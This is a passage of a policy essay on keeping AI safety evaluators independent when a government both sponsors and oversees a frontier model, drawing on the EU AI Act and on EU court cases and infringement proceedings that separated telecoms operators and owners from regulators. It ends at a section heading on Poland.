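# Keeping evaluators independent when a government both builds and oversees a frontier AI model

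## The conflict of interest when one government builds and evaluates

On 2 December 2026, seven European governments and the European Commission announced the European Future AI Initiative, a joint AI laboratory that will pool public computing capacity and private investment (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission also has the exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

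If the laboratory succeeds, Commission officials will have to judge the safety of a model that the Commission helped bring about. This is a conflict of interest because the Commission gains if they find the model safe and loses if they find it unsafe. The conflict does not depend on anyone behaving badly, and it exists before there is a model to evaluate, since Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

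For much of the twentieth century, European states owned the telephone, postal and energy companies they also regulated, and EU law gradually made them separate the two roles. The same conflict of interest now arises with publicly built AI models, meaning those that a government funds, hosts on public computers, co-owns or develops with its own staff. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An evaluator is the body that tests such a model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards and reports what it finds.

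### What a safety evaluation is and what it decides

Testers begin a safety evaluation by picking a harm, such as helping a novice to grow a dangerous virus or breaking into a company's network, and turning it into tasks that they can score. They then give the model tools, let it try many times and rewrite their instructions to get its best performance, since a poor score may only reflect poor instructions. They also attack the safeguards, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. Finally, they compare the results with a threshold, often what a person could do without the model's help, and report whether the model has crossed it.

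Each of these steps leaves room for judgement. Testers who spend two days instead of two weeks, or who leave out a tool that a real attacker would have, will tend to report a lower score, even though every number in their report is accurate. An outside reader cannot easily tell whether a low score reflects a safe model or limited testing.

In the EU, the developer is the first to test its model. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date protocols and document their adversarial testing (deliberate attacks on the model), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Systemic risk comes with the most capable models and can spread at scale, seriously affecting public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Public developers are not exempt, because the legal definition of a provider, reproduced in Springlex's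 *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, includes a "public authority, agency or other body". *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, grants that developers know their own models and have all the material to hand, but warns that entities evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and also supports European AI development, can test a model a second time. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the European AI Board, on which the member states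 sit. The Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code, and it may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

The evaluation result informs a decision on whether, and in what form, the model stays on the market. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the European Commission may request that the provider reduce that risk. Under its *Article 93*, the Commission may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or it may accept the provider's own commitments, make them binding and close the matter. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their global annual turnover. The Commission nevertheless calls its technical dialogues with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

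Officials choose whether to test, whether to bring in outsiders and whether to act on the findings, and they depend throughout on what the provider tells them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand documents as the foundation of the whole structure. National authorities cannot step in if the Commission chooses badly. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes a hybrid system in which member states and the Commission share enforcement, but the Commission alone enforces the obligations of general-purpose model providers.

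### Six roles and how they bend a verdict

A state can own a model, through shares in the developer or rights in the model itself, or fund one with grants or free computing time without owning it. It can operate the model, with public employees training it or running the service, or be a customer whose ministries use it. It can also write the rules that the model must meet and evaluate the model against them. Ownership alone has an international standard for the officials responsible for it, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which ministers revised in May 2024.

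Many combinations of government roles do little harm. A government that both funds and uses a model, for example, has good reason to want a safe one. The conflict of interest arises when that government also evaluates the model.

A government that owns the model it evaluates may have to publish findings that lower the value of its own property, so it has a reason to make the tests lenient. A government that only funds the model has no shares to protect, but a minister who announced a billion-euro programme has a reputation to protect and can benefit from a delay. For example, the evaluators might finish in March and the report come out in July, after the launch. When the operator evaluates the model, the people who trained it also design its tests. They know which tasks it handles well and can come to favour those tasks without any bad intent.

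Customers create a different pressure because they come to depend on the product. If the tax office and the hospitals already rely on the model, a recall would stop their work, and the minister in charge would quickly hear about it. A security service may also want an ability that an evaluator ought to flag.

A state that owns a product and also makes the rules for it can change what counts as passing, so it does not need a lenient evaluator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned US power producer, resisted federal environmental and endangered-species law to build the Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative disputes and court decisions, then won an exemption through legislation, as Konisky and Teodoro (2015) recount in *When Governments Regulate Governments*. The equivalent for AI would be a government setting the danger threshold just above what its own model can do.

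An authority that owns one model and evaluates all of them can also hold competitors to a harsher standard, by testing their models for longer and publishing the results sooner. This possibility hurts even an honest evaluator, because a deserved verdict against an American or Chinese model will look like protection for the home product, and the foreign developer will say so.

Konisky and Teodoro offer a reason to expect regulators to go easier on public bodies than on firms. In their theory, a regulator penalises a violation when the drawbacks of tolerating it outweigh those of punishing it, and punishing a public body has greater drawbacks than punishing a firm. The public body has political allies and wins its appeals more often. The public that the regulator serves ends up paying its fines, and closure is rarely a realistic threat. The US Environmental Protection Agency, they note, could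 hardly shut down the Navy. In their comparison of public and private facilities under American clean-air and drinking-water law, the public ones broke the rules more often and regulators were less likely to penalise them for it, which fits the theory.

Some evidence points the other way. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, suggest that motives other than money may lead managers of publicly owned sewage works to respond more strongly when a regulator intervenes. That would make enforcement against public bodies more useful, though no more likely. A flagship AI laboratory would also have more powerful political supporters than a waterworks, so punishing it would probably be politically harder than punishing any facility in the American data.

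The AI Act sets lower maximum fines for EU institutions than for companies. EU institutions face fines of up to €1.5 million for prohibited AI practices and €750,000 for other breaches, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100*, and the money goes into the EU's general budget. For companies, the corresponding limits are €35 million or 7% of global turnover, and €15 million or 3%, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). A laboratory with its own legal personality would probably count as an ordinary provider and face the company limits, but the lower ones might apply to a model that an EU institution built into its own services.

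### The ladder of separation

Governments usually respond to the conflict by moving the evaluator away from the developer. How far they move it varies a great deal. From nearest to farthest, the main positions are these:

1. The same team builds and tests. Engineers at a national computing centre train a model and then sign its safety report. One commenter whom NTIA quotes called developers' certification of their own software "a clear conflict of interest".
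2. A separate unit tests, inside the same organisation. Until Congress broke it up in 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission had one staff to promote nuclear power and another to license reactors, and both worked for the same commissioners.
3. A separate agency tests, under the same minister. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged until 2012 to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Such an agency has its own name and director, but when it disagrees with the promoters, one minister settles the matter.
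4. An agency under another minister tests. After the Fukushima accident Japan put its new nuclear regulator under the environment ministry. Disputes now have to go up to the cabinet, which is an improvement unless the project is the whole cabinet's priority.
5. A body tests that answers to parliament and whose position a statute protects. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government departments, is an officer of the House of Commons, and no minister can dismiss the holder of the post.
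6. A body outside the state tests. Which?, the British consumers' association, buys the appliances it tests and lives largely on subscriptions.

Putting evaluation in a separate unit, or in a separate agency under the same minister, is functional separation, because different people build and evaluate the model but someone above them is responsible for both. Structural separation requires an evaluator that has no part in owning or controlling the developer and answers to a different authority. The AI Office is a unit of the Commission, which is a sponsor of the new laboratory, so building and evaluation are currently separated only functionally at best.

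The ladder isn't a ranking, because evaluators differ in both access and incentives. The consumer group Which? can buy a kettle to test, but nobody can buy an unreleased frontier model, so an evaluator outside the state can test one only if the developer allows it. The team that built the model has all the access it needs but little reason to look for its own mistakes.

### Separation and independence guarantees

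Separating the evaluating body from the builder settles who controls whom, but not what happens to that body after it delivers an unwelcome verdict. Independence guarantees address this through rules on who appoints and dismisses the head of the evaluating body, whether anyone may give it instructions, who sets its budget, and who hires its staff.

A government can give evaluators structural separation without protection from political pressure, or the reverse. An evaluation agency under the justice ministry would be structurally separate from the digital ministry that built the model. But if its director served at the government's pleasure and the cabinet renewed its budget every year, the government could still easily intimidate the director. A chief tester inside the laboratory, by contrast, might have a ten-year contract and a fixed budget. Nobody could sack her, but she would depend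 on the people she was testing for her data, her colleagues and her next job.

Under the AI Act, the Commission may appoint outside experts as evaluators. They need not be Commission staff, which gives them some separation, but the Commission decides whether to use them and adopts the rules for selecting them.

### How EU law reaches a state that breaks the rules

A government will not readily prosecute itself for breaking the rules on separation and independence that bind it. In the EU, the Commission can bring an infringement proceeding against the member state, based on its own investigation or a complaint. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which the government must answer, usually within two months. If the answer does not satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion, which is a formal request to comply that explains the breach. The government usually has another two months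 to comply, after which the Commission may refer the case to the Court of Justice.

A first judgment requires the state to correct the breach, generally without a fine. The exception is for directives, which are EU laws that each state must write into its own legislation. If a state fails to report in time how it has done this, the Commission may ask for penalties at once. If a government ignores a judgment, the Commission may refer it to the court again and propose a lump sum, a daily payment or both. The Commission considers the importance of the rule, the length of the breach and the country's ability to pay, and the court sets the amount. Most cases settle before they reach the court, according to the European Commission's *Infringement procedure*. The state is responsible whoever committed the breach, including a regional authority, a court or a private company under state control.

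By the end of 2007, the European Commission had opened some 90 cases over the EU's telecoms rules, including at least one against every member state, according to EUbusiness' *Implementation and enforcement of EU Telecoms rules* (2009). Some concerned the independence and powers of national regulators, the public bodies that apply sector rules to operators. At least 14 cases closed without going to court because the governments agreed to comply.

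The procedure could not be used to challenge the Commission's oversight of a European AI laboratory, because the Commission brings it against member states. Someone who thinks the Commission has been too lenient with a model it sponsors would have to ask the EU courts to annul a particular decision, and a private company must normally show that the decision concerns it directly. Complaints would not solve the problem, because they go to the Commission. In telecoms, anyone could complain to it about a state. Under the AI Act, firms that build on a general-purpose model can complain to it about the model's provider, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

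Private parties can also challenge a member state's rules in court, even if the Commission is unwilling to act. Suppose a state telephone company also decides which telephones people may connect to its network, and prosecutors charge a shopkeeper with selling telephones it never approved. The shopkeeper argues in court that EU law forbids a company to judge its rivals' products. The national judge may pause the trial and ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law; a court whose rulings cannot be appealed must normally ask. The Court of Justice answers the question of law and leaves the verdict to the national judge, who must set aside any national rule that conflicts with the answer. Courts in the other member states follow the same interpretation, so the ruling can end similar arrangements in other countries too.

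## How telephone monopolies lost the power to approve equipment, 1988–1993

In Belgium in the 1980s, a household's first telephone came with the line, and only the state-owned operator, the Régie des Télégraphes et des Téléphones (RTT), could supply it. Customers could buy a second telephone from a shop, but they could connect it only if the RTT had granted type approval, an official decision that a kind of equipment meets technical requirements and may be sold or connected. The RTT wrote those requirements, checked telephones against them and decided which ones passed. It also sold second telephones. The *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* (1989), written to advise the Court of Justice on a case before the judges decided it, explains that the RTT's own models needed no approval because subscribers could connect anything the RTT had either supplied or approved.

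Most member states had a similar arrangement, and it had a practical justification. National networks differed technically, so a telephone that worked well in one country might disturb another country's network or endanger the people who maintained it. The operator also knew its own network best. But an approving body could use this power to keep competitors out, as France's postal authorities had done. In 1985 the Court ruled against France because those authorities had repeatedly refused, without good reason, to approve British franking machines, which print postage on envelopes.

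### The Green Paper and the two directives

*Towards a Dynamic European Economy* (1987), the European Commission's Green Paper, or consultation document, on telecoms, called for an end to the state-owned operators' double role. The Commission wanted to open the market in telephones, modems and new network services to competition, with these operators competing alongside private firms. An operator that did so could no longer be "referee and player". The Commission therefore proposed to separate the operators' commercial work from four regulatory tasks: licensing, type approval and binding specifications, the allocation of radio frequencies, and supervision of how people used the network. It left each country to decide whether its operator should be public or private.

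Less than a year later, the European Commission issued *Commission Directive 88/301/EEC* (1988), which covered "terminal equipment", meaning telephones, fax machines and anything else that people connect to a public network. Under Article 6, member states had until 1 July 1989 to transfer the work of drawing up technical specifications, monitoring how they were applied and granting type approval to a body independent of every public or private undertaking that offered telecoms goods or services. In the preamble, the Commission explained that a competitor could not monitor the rules "in view of the obvious conflict of interest".

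Other articles supported this one by requiring governments to publish their specifications and approval procedures. Otherwise, a manufacturer could not know what requirements its product had to meet, how long approval would take, or what it would cost. Governments also had to report to the Commission every year, and the report outline included a line for the name of the independent body.

The European Commission's *Commission Directive 90/388/EEC* (1990) extended to services the separation already required for equipment. From 1 July 1991, Article 7 required an independent body to grant operating licences, control type approval and mandatory specifications, allocate frequencies and supervise the conditions of use. The Commission added the allocation of telephone numbers in 1996. The body had to be independent only of the "telecommunications organizations", the operators with special or exclusive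 rights over the network. Article 6 of the earlier directive had also barred ordinary private sellers of telephones from the role.

In the preamble to its 1990 directive, the Commission argued that an operator that regulates its competitors can decide, or at least heavily influence, what they are able to offer. It concluded that combining operation and regulation was itself an abuse of the operator's dominant position, and that a state that created this combination by law was breaking the Treaty. On this view, the conflict of interest was enough to establish a breach, even without evidence of an unfair decision.

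### France challenges the directive

The Commission had adopted the 1988 directive on its own authority, without a vote by the member states, under a Treaty article that let it specify governments' obligations in their dealings with public undertakings. France asked the Court to annul the directive in *Case C-202/88 French Republic, supported by Italy, Belgium, Germany and Greece*. Another Advocate General, Tesauro (1992), later pointed out in *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro delivered on 3 June 1992* that the governments had attacked the directive only on formal grounds, disputing the Commission's power to issue it but not its aim of opening the market.

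In 1991 the European Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission could lay down general rules of this kind, and it left Article 6 in place. It repeated its reasoning in *Procureur du Roi v Jean-Marie Lagauche and others* (1993). The Treaty provided for undistorted competition, which requires that firms have equal opportunities. Firms do not have equal opportunities if one of them sells terminal equipment and also draws up the specifications, monitors their application and grants type approval. The argument is about that firm's position, so it applies even if the firm is honest.

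### A Brussels shop and the question of proof

The Court applied the same reasoning to an actual operator in RTT v GB-Inno-BM, decided in December 1991. GB-Inno-BM, a Belgian retailer, sold cheap telephones from outside the Community that the RTT had not approved. The RTT sued in the Brussels commercial court because the shops had not warned customers that they could not legally connect the telephones, though it did not object to the sales themselves. GB-Inno-BM replied that it had no duty to mention an approval requirement that was unlawful because the body granting approval was also a competitor.

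The directive could not settle the dispute because Article 6 did not apply until July 1989. The Brussels court therefore asked whether the Treaty alone forbade the arrangement.

Darmon advised the judges that it did not. The tests protected the network, they applied to Belgian and foreign telephones alike, and the fee was the same for both. He could not see how the tester's identity, by itself, made importing harder. He noted that in the franking-machine case the Court had condemned how the French postal authorities used their power but had not objected to their having it. The Court had likewise accepted that a car manufacturer could hold the exclusive right to certify that its vehicles conformed to the rules, and had looked for abuse, such as excessive fees, in how the manufacturer used that right.

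Darmon conceded that misuse was more likely when the approving body also sold telephones. But he argued that the Treaty prohibited abuse of a dominant position, not the likelihood of it, and he found it unacceptable to presume abuse rather than require proof. He preferred to let traders whose telephones failed the approval process appeal to a national court, where the judge could examine the technical reasons with the help of experts. Apparently only Italy, Ireland and Luxembourg would have had to change their procedures.

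The judges followed part of this advice. They held that the Treaty's rules on the free movement of goods allow a public undertaking to approve telephones it has not supplied only if traders can challenge its decisions in court.

On competition, however, the judges ruled against the RTT. It had argued that Belgium could be at fault only if the RTT had actually abused its power, for example by discriminating against rivals, and that the Brussels court had reported no such abuse. The judges held that the Treaty forbade a state to extend an operator's monopoly over the network into the market for telephones without an objective justification. Belgium had done so by letting the RTT decide which of its rivals' telephones people could connect, so GB-Inno-BM did not need to prove that the RTT had ever refused a good telephone. An independent body had to make those decisions.

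Darmon's objection has some force, since a state can be in breach under this ruling even if its operator tests every product fairly. But bias would often have been impossible to prove. The operator gives a technical reason for each refusal and holds the test results that might show the reason to be a pretext. In the franking-machine case, the bias was discovered because the refusals formed a pattern. A trader with one rejected telephone has no pattern to show, and a manufacturer that expects an unfair test may never apply. Appeals help only those who have received a decision, and the body that wrote the specifications can still write the next set.

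### Two directorates of one ministry

France had taken equipment approval away from its network operator by the time its own cases reached the Court. Until 1989 France Télécom, the telecoms directorate of the posts and telecommunications ministry, ran the network, set commercial policy, wrote the specifications and approved equipment. A decree of 19 May 1989, six weeks before the directive's deadline, moved specifications, monitoring and type approval to a new directorate for general regulation. Both directorates were in the same ministry, so the separation was only functional.

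French prosecutors meanwhile charged traders who sold unapproved equipment. One of them, Annick Neny, had sold fax machines on 5 April 1990, and the police court in Vichy asked the European Court of Justice whether the directive allowed the state to punish her. The Court's judgment, *Criminal proceedings against Annick Neny, née Taillandier* (1993), usually known as Taillandier, is the clearest ruling on separation inside a government.

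Article 6 requires independence from "undertakings", so the judges first had to decide whether a government department could be one. They held that it could, because a body that carries on industrial or commercial activities counts as a public undertaking even if it has no legal personality separate from the state. Otherwise a government could have escaped the directive by running its telephone business from inside a ministry, and the rules would have varied between countries depending on how each had organised its operator.

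The judges then found that the new directorate was not independent, explaining in one sentence that the directorates of a single authority "cannot be regarded as independent of each other". They did not ask whether the regulatory directorate had its own staff, had received instructions from the commercial side, or had ever favoured France Télécom's products, probably because the answers could not have changed the result. Both directorates belonged to a ministry that was in the telephone business, and whoever settled disputes between them was also responsible for that business. France therefore could not punish traders for lacking a certificate from the regulatory directorate.

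On the same day, 27 October 1993, the European Court of Justice reached the same conclusion about the French system in *Criminal proceedings against Francine Gillon, née Decoster* (1993), another prosecution of a trader. Tesauro, who advised on both cases, had written that a transfer of type approval to another directorate "would not substantially change matters". He thought the French system would have fallen short even if its rules had let a laboratory with no connection to the ministry certify equipment, because the laboratory would still have measured the equipment against specifications that the operator's own administration had written.

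In February 1994, four months after the two judgments, a Paris court was still asking whether the French approval procedure was compatible with the directive, according to the European Court of Justice (1995). The case concerned Thierry Tranchant, whom prosecutors had charged with advertising unapproved cordless telephones and answering machines between November 1992 and February 1993. Tesauro again advised that the French rule was unlawful, European Voice (1995) reported.

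### Why Lagauche came out differently

A third judgment of 27 October 1993 went partly in the state's favour. Belgian prosecutors had charged Jean-Marie Lagauche and seven others over cordless telephones and a pair of walkie-talkies, and Pierre Evrard over a cordless telephone and eleven radio sets. The RTT had approved none of the equipment, though one of Evrard's sets carried the approval mark of the German post office.

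For part of the case, the answer was the same as in France. The directive applied where the equipment connected to the public network and the events took place after 1 July 1989. Belgium admitted that it had not separated the tasks by then, so it could not punish people for selling such equipment without the RTT's approval.

The directive did not cover earlier events or radio sets that never connect to the public network, so the judges could apply only the Treaty, and they found no breach of it. In GB-Inno-BM the RTT had set the technical requirements for telephones itself, but under the Belgian law on radio equipment the minister set them, as part of the government's ordinary job of preventing interference on the public airwaves. The RTT's "sole task" in type approval was to check whether a model met those requirements. The German mark did not help Evrard, because the two countries had not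 harmonised their systems and a set that was harmless in Germany might cause interference in Belgium.

The distinction makes sense up to a point. A body that writes the requirements can write them to exclude a rival's product, while a body that only checks whether a transmitter stays below ten milliwatts has much less room to do so. The judges also mentioned only that the RTT was allowed to run radio services, and did not find that it sold radio sets in competition with the defendants. But the minister who set the requirements also had authority over the RTT, so the two were less separate than they appeared. A tester also has some power, since it can work slowly or read an ambiguous requirement strictly. The judges had just listed monitoring and approval among the three tasks that a seller of equipment should not have, and they did not explain why moving the third to the minister made the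 other two acceptable.

After GB-Inno-BM, Tesauro thought the July 1989 deadline was almost unnecessary because the Treaty already required the roles to be separated. Lagauche showed that he was partly wrong. The Treaty alone was enough to stop an operator that controlled the whole process, but Article 6, which listed the tasks to be separated and set the deadline, was needed to stop an operator that only did the checking.

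### Fair to competitors, but how good were the tests?

All these judgments rest on the principle of equal opportunity between competitors. Judges could apply it without any technical knowledge, deciding the cases from organisation charts and decrees. But the principle protects telephone sellers and helps users only indirectly.

Article 6 set no requirements for the new body's skills, equipment or budget, or for how thorough its tests must be. An independent body that approved every telephone after a ten-minute inspection would have satisfied it, because all sellers would have been treated equally. In GB-Inno-BM, the Commission did raise the content of the RTT's specifications, but only to show that some were stricter than the network required. Darmon found this "somewhat surprising" and said it was not the Court's task in such a case to judge the specifications' technical merits.

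The litigation could hardly have exposed the opposite error, a test that is too lenient, because traders have a reason to sue when their products fail but not when the test is too easy on them. For example, the telephones that the RTT supplied were exempt from approval, so no outsider checked them at all. A safety engineer might see this as perhaps the weakest part of the system, yet the case was decided on what the RTT could do to other sellers. For a publicly built AI model, the greater worry is leniency towards the state's own product.

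The argument from competition also works only if there is a competitor. If the RTT had been the only seller of telephones, as it was for the first telephone in each home, its control of the tests would not have put any rival at a disadvantage. The directive partly solves this problem, because Article 6 applies whether or not anyone has lost a sale.

The rulings also did not make telephones any safer in the short run. The French rules that the Court set aside were meant to protect users and the network. In the Taillandier case, the state lost its power to punish the seller without anyone having to establish whether the fax machines were safe. A government therefore has a strong reason to set up an independent body quickly, because it cannot enforce its own safety checks until it does. In the meantime, unsafe equipment can be sold along with the safe.

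The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2008/63/EC* (2008), which replaced the 1988 directive, still requires an independent body to monitor the specifications, but it no longer mentions drawing them up or granting type approval.

Article 6 required the body to be independent of undertakings, but it also left open how independent the body had to be of the state. Under Taillandier, two directorates of the same authority did not meet the requirement. The judges did not have to decide whether a separate agency would count as independent if it reported to the minister who ran the telephone company, or whether a ministry that only owned shares in the operator could keep regulating it. Governments across Europe were about to face that question as they turned their telephone administrations into companies and kept the shares, and later telecoms laws dealt with ownership directly.

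## Separating the owner from the regulator in telecoms and post

In December 1994, EU ministers committed most member states to opening telephone calls and networks to full competition by 1 January 1998 (Walden, *European Union Communications Law*, 2018). New operators would need radio frequencies, telephone numbers and access to the old operator's lines, and a public body had to decide who got them and on what terms. A ministry that held shares in the old operator and handed out frequencies could help its company without running a network or writing technical specifications.

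Suppose a ministry owns a third of a telephone company and has one block of frequencies left to award. A rival has the better plan for using it, but if the rival wins, the ministry's company loses customers, pays a smaller dividend and fetches less when the government sells it. The ministry can prevent this without rigging the award. It can postpone the decision for a year, or require the winner to cover the whole country within months, which only its own company could do because it already has masts everywhere.

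### The separation clause

*Directive 2002/21/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), usually called the Framework Directive, covers governments that own shares in telecoms operators. It took effect in July 2003. Article 3(2) requires a national regulator to be legally distinct from, and functionally independent of, every organisation that provides telecoms networks, equipment or services, whether public or private. This continues the approach of the 1988 and 1990 directives. States that keep ownership or control of an operator must also ensure "effective structural separation" between regulation and the "activities associated with ownership or control".

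Those activities include voting at shareholders' meetings, choosing directors, collecting dividends and deciding when to sell. The duty applies even if the state holds only a minority stake. For example, the European Commission enforced it against Slovakia when the state held 49% of the main telephone company and a German firm held the rest.

The clause separates ownership from the regulatory *function*, not just from the regulator. Setting up an independent agency is not enough if a ministry keeps both the shares and some of the regulatory work. In most of the cases the Commission brought, the country had a telecoms regulator with its own name and staff, but a ministry still planned frequencies or gave out numbers.

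The duty also covers more than telephone companies. Walden explains that the 2002 laws brought all transmission networks under one set of rules because telephone, television and computer networks had begun to carry the same things. The legal definition of a network includes radio and television broadcasting networks, but not the programmes they carry. A state that had sold its telephone company could still breach the duty through a company that owned television masts.

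The European Electronic Communications Code, Directive 2018/1972, replaced the Framework Directive and repeats the separation duty in Article 6. It explicitly applies the independence requirement to "other competent authorities" as well as the national regulator, so a ministry with a few regulatory tasks can't argue that it falls outside the rule because it isn't a regulator.

### What governments may keep

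A state can comply without selling its stake in an operator. The Framework Directive's preamble does not change each country's system of property ownership, in line with the EU Treaty, which does not favour private ownership over public. It also leaves states free to organise their own institutions, so they can divide regulatory work among several bodies if each is independent of the operators.

The Journal of Regulation's *Estonia is pursued by the European Commission* (2012) draws the same conclusion. In its account, EU law lets a state own an operator and still regulate, without privatising the operator or creating an independent agency, as long as it keeps its roles as regulator and operator separate. The paper calls this "functional separation", although the directive uses the word "structural".

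The difference in wording points to an uncertainty in the directive, which does not define "effective" or set a minimum distance between the two jobs. The Court of Justice had already held in 1993 that two directorates of one ministry are not independent of each other. Two ministries are more separate, but they still answer to one cabinet. In individual countries, the Commission has accepted less than a regulator entirely outside the government, though a strict reading of the clause might require one.

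### Estonia and its television masts

Levira runs Estonia's largest television and radio broadcasting network and also provides wireless broadband. In the early 2010s the state owned 51% of it, and the French company Télédiffusion de France owned 49%. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications exercised the state's control. According to MediaLaws, the same ministry managed radio frequencies and telephone numbers and was responsible for universal service, the guarantee that everyone can get basic telecoms services at an affordable price.

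Of these tasks, managing frequencies mattered most to Levira. A broadcasting network cannot operate without them, and mobile companies want many of the same ones. The choice between giving a band to television or to mobile internet affects how much Levira can grow and how strong its broadband rivals will be. EU law also lets a government compensate an operator for providing universal service at a loss, so a ministry that owns one of the candidates has an interest in who is chosen and how much the state pays. Control over telephone numbers probably mattered less to a broadcasting company, though a new telephone operator cannot sign up customers without them.

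The Commission opened an infringement proceeding against Estonia in September 2011 and sent a reasoned opinion in June 2012. On 30 May 2013 it decided to refer Estonia to the Court of Justice because the national law had not changed.

In its *Digital Agenda* release announcing the referral, the European Commission objected to the ministry's two roles and warned that they could harm competition. It did not accuse the ministry of favouring Levira in any particular award. The Commission was applying to an owner the same reasoning that the Court had applied to the Belgian telephone operator in 1991.

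A ministry spokesman said that Estonia's government was already removing the cause of the complaint, according to Postimees' *Commission takes Estonia to court over telecoms regulation*. The cabinet had agreed in principle on 14 February 2013 to sell the state's 51% stake, and the ministry had told the Commission that it was preparing the sale. The Commission still went ahead with the referral. Until a sale went through, the ministry would still manage frequencies and control a company that used them.

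The sale then ran into a problem unrelated to telecoms regulation. Levira managed the Tallinn television tower, which Soviet troops tried to capture in August 1991, as Estonia was regaining its independence. In February 2014 the ministry announced that the state and TDF would sell their shares together. In May a newspaper reported that the new economy minister, Urve Palo, had decided to cancel the sale, partly for security reasons and partly because of what the tower meant to Estonians. A buyer could have closed the tower to the public in 2017. On 5 June the cabinet decided to continue with the sale but keep control over the use of the tower, according to The Baltic Course's *Government decides to keep control over Tallinn TV tower* (2014).

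Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the government later decided against privatising Levira because of its importance to national security. By then the finance ministry controlled the company, so the economy ministry was no longer both owner and regulator. The dispute apparently ended without a judgment from the Court.

Estonia could have complied much sooner by moving the shares to another ministry, which needed only a government decision. It chose a remedy that depended on finding a buyer, agreeing terms with a French co-owner and settling the future of a national monument, none of which the directive required. The outcome also shows that a state can keep a company for security reasons and still meet the separation rule. This matters for AI because governments are likely to give the same reasons for owning a laboratory.

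### Slovakia moves its shares

Slovakia took the shorter route, but it still needed years of pressure. Deutsche Telekom, the German operator, bought 51% of Slovak Telekom in 2000. In December 2004 the Slovak transport, posts and telecommunications ministry held 34% and the state's privatisation agency, the National Property Fund, held 15%, according to the European Commission's *Merger Procedure Article 6(1)(b) Decision* (2004). The ministry also drafted the country's telecoms laws.

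In April 2005 the Commission sent Slovakia a letter of formal notice about several differences between its law and the Framework Directive. Slovakia amended the law but initially left the ministry with both roles, according to EUbusiness' *Infringement proceedings under EU telecoms rules* (2008). In May 2007 the transport ministry agreed to transfer its 34% to the economy ministry, free of charge, by the end of June. The economy ministry would also exercise the shareholder's rights over the privatisation agency's 15%, bringing the state's whole 49% under one ministry.

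The Commission accepted this and closed the case in January 2008. The remedy had taken almost three years from the first letter. A later Commission release dates the start of the separation case to 2006, which would make the time taken closer to two years.

The state's financial interest in Slovak Telekom was the same size after the transfer, and the ministers who had to weigh that interest against fair regulation still sat in the same cabinet. But the officials who wrote telecoms law no longer managed the shares, and the company's managers could no longer complain about regulation to a ministry that was both their shareholder and the author of the rules. If the economy ministry wanted a rule that favoured the company, it had to ask another ministry. The request might succeed, but a second minister would have to agree to it and could later have to explain why.

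The transfer also improved the telecoms regulator's position, perhaps unintentionally. Valjent reported in *Ministry gives up telecom shares* (2007) that the transport ministry financed the regulator, so until 2007 the regulator depended on funding from a shareholder in the biggest company it supervised. After the transfer it still depended on a ministry, but not one that held the shares.

Separation did not stop politicians from interfering with the regulator. In December 2008, less than a year after the Commission closed the case, the Slovak parliament dismissed the regulator's chairman before his term ended, according to the Commission release *Commissie verwelkomt nieuwe Slowaakse regels over onafhankelijkheid telecommunicatieregulator en eindigt juridische stappen* (2010). The Commission had to open a new case under the rules on dismissal.

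### Romania and the tasks left behind

Romania's communications ministry held the state's interests in the telephone operator Romtelecom and the broadcasting network Radiocom. It also adopted the national frequency plan and prepared the government's decisions on managing the radio spectrum. The European Commission opened a case about separating ownership from regulation on 29 October 2009.

According to SeeNews' *EU demands Romania to separate regulatory from ownership functions in telecoms*, the ministry replied that the Commission had misunderstood the situation and was "actually forcing the privatisation" of both companies when the market made a sale impossible. But Romania could have complied without selling either company, by moving the shares to another ministry, as Slovakia had done two years earlier, or by giving the frequency work to its telecoms regulator, ANCOM.

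Romania was reforming ANCOM at the time because of a separate infringement case. The government had restructured the regulator by emergency decree four times in five years and had replaced its president in 2008 despite a court order. In 2009 it placed ANCOM under parliamentary control. When the Senate approved the change in May 2010, the ministry announced that Romania had met all the conditions for ending the case (Stoican and Cojocariu, 2010, *ANCOM Regulated in Response to Infringement Proceedings*).

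In November 2010 the Commission closed its case about ANCOM's independence but sent Romania a reasoned opinion in the separation case (linked2balkannews, *Commission acts against Lithuania and Romania to ensure impartial regulation of telecoms*, 2010). Thirteen months after the first letter, the ministry was still responsible for both the companies and the spectrum work. The reform had made the regulator much more independent of the government, but could not make the ministry impartial in the decisions the ministry still made.

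A frequency plan can involve both policy and regulation. It carries out choices that elected governments are entitled to make, such as putting rural broadband ahead of extra television channels, but it also determines which companies can compete before a regulator has awarded any licence. Lithuania had a similar disagreement with the Commission, which objected to the transport and communications minister taking part in allocating frequencies. BNS's *Lithuania rejects EU criticism over telecoms regulation* reported that a senior ministry official rejected the criticism. In November 2010 the Commission decided to take Lithuania to court.

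The Commission considered a ministry that owns an operator to be regulating even when it only prepares spectrum decisions for the cabinet. Advocate General Tesauro had made much the same point about the specifications for French telephone equipment. The same reasoning would apply to a ministry that owned an AI model and set its danger threshold.

### Poland's dismissible regulator

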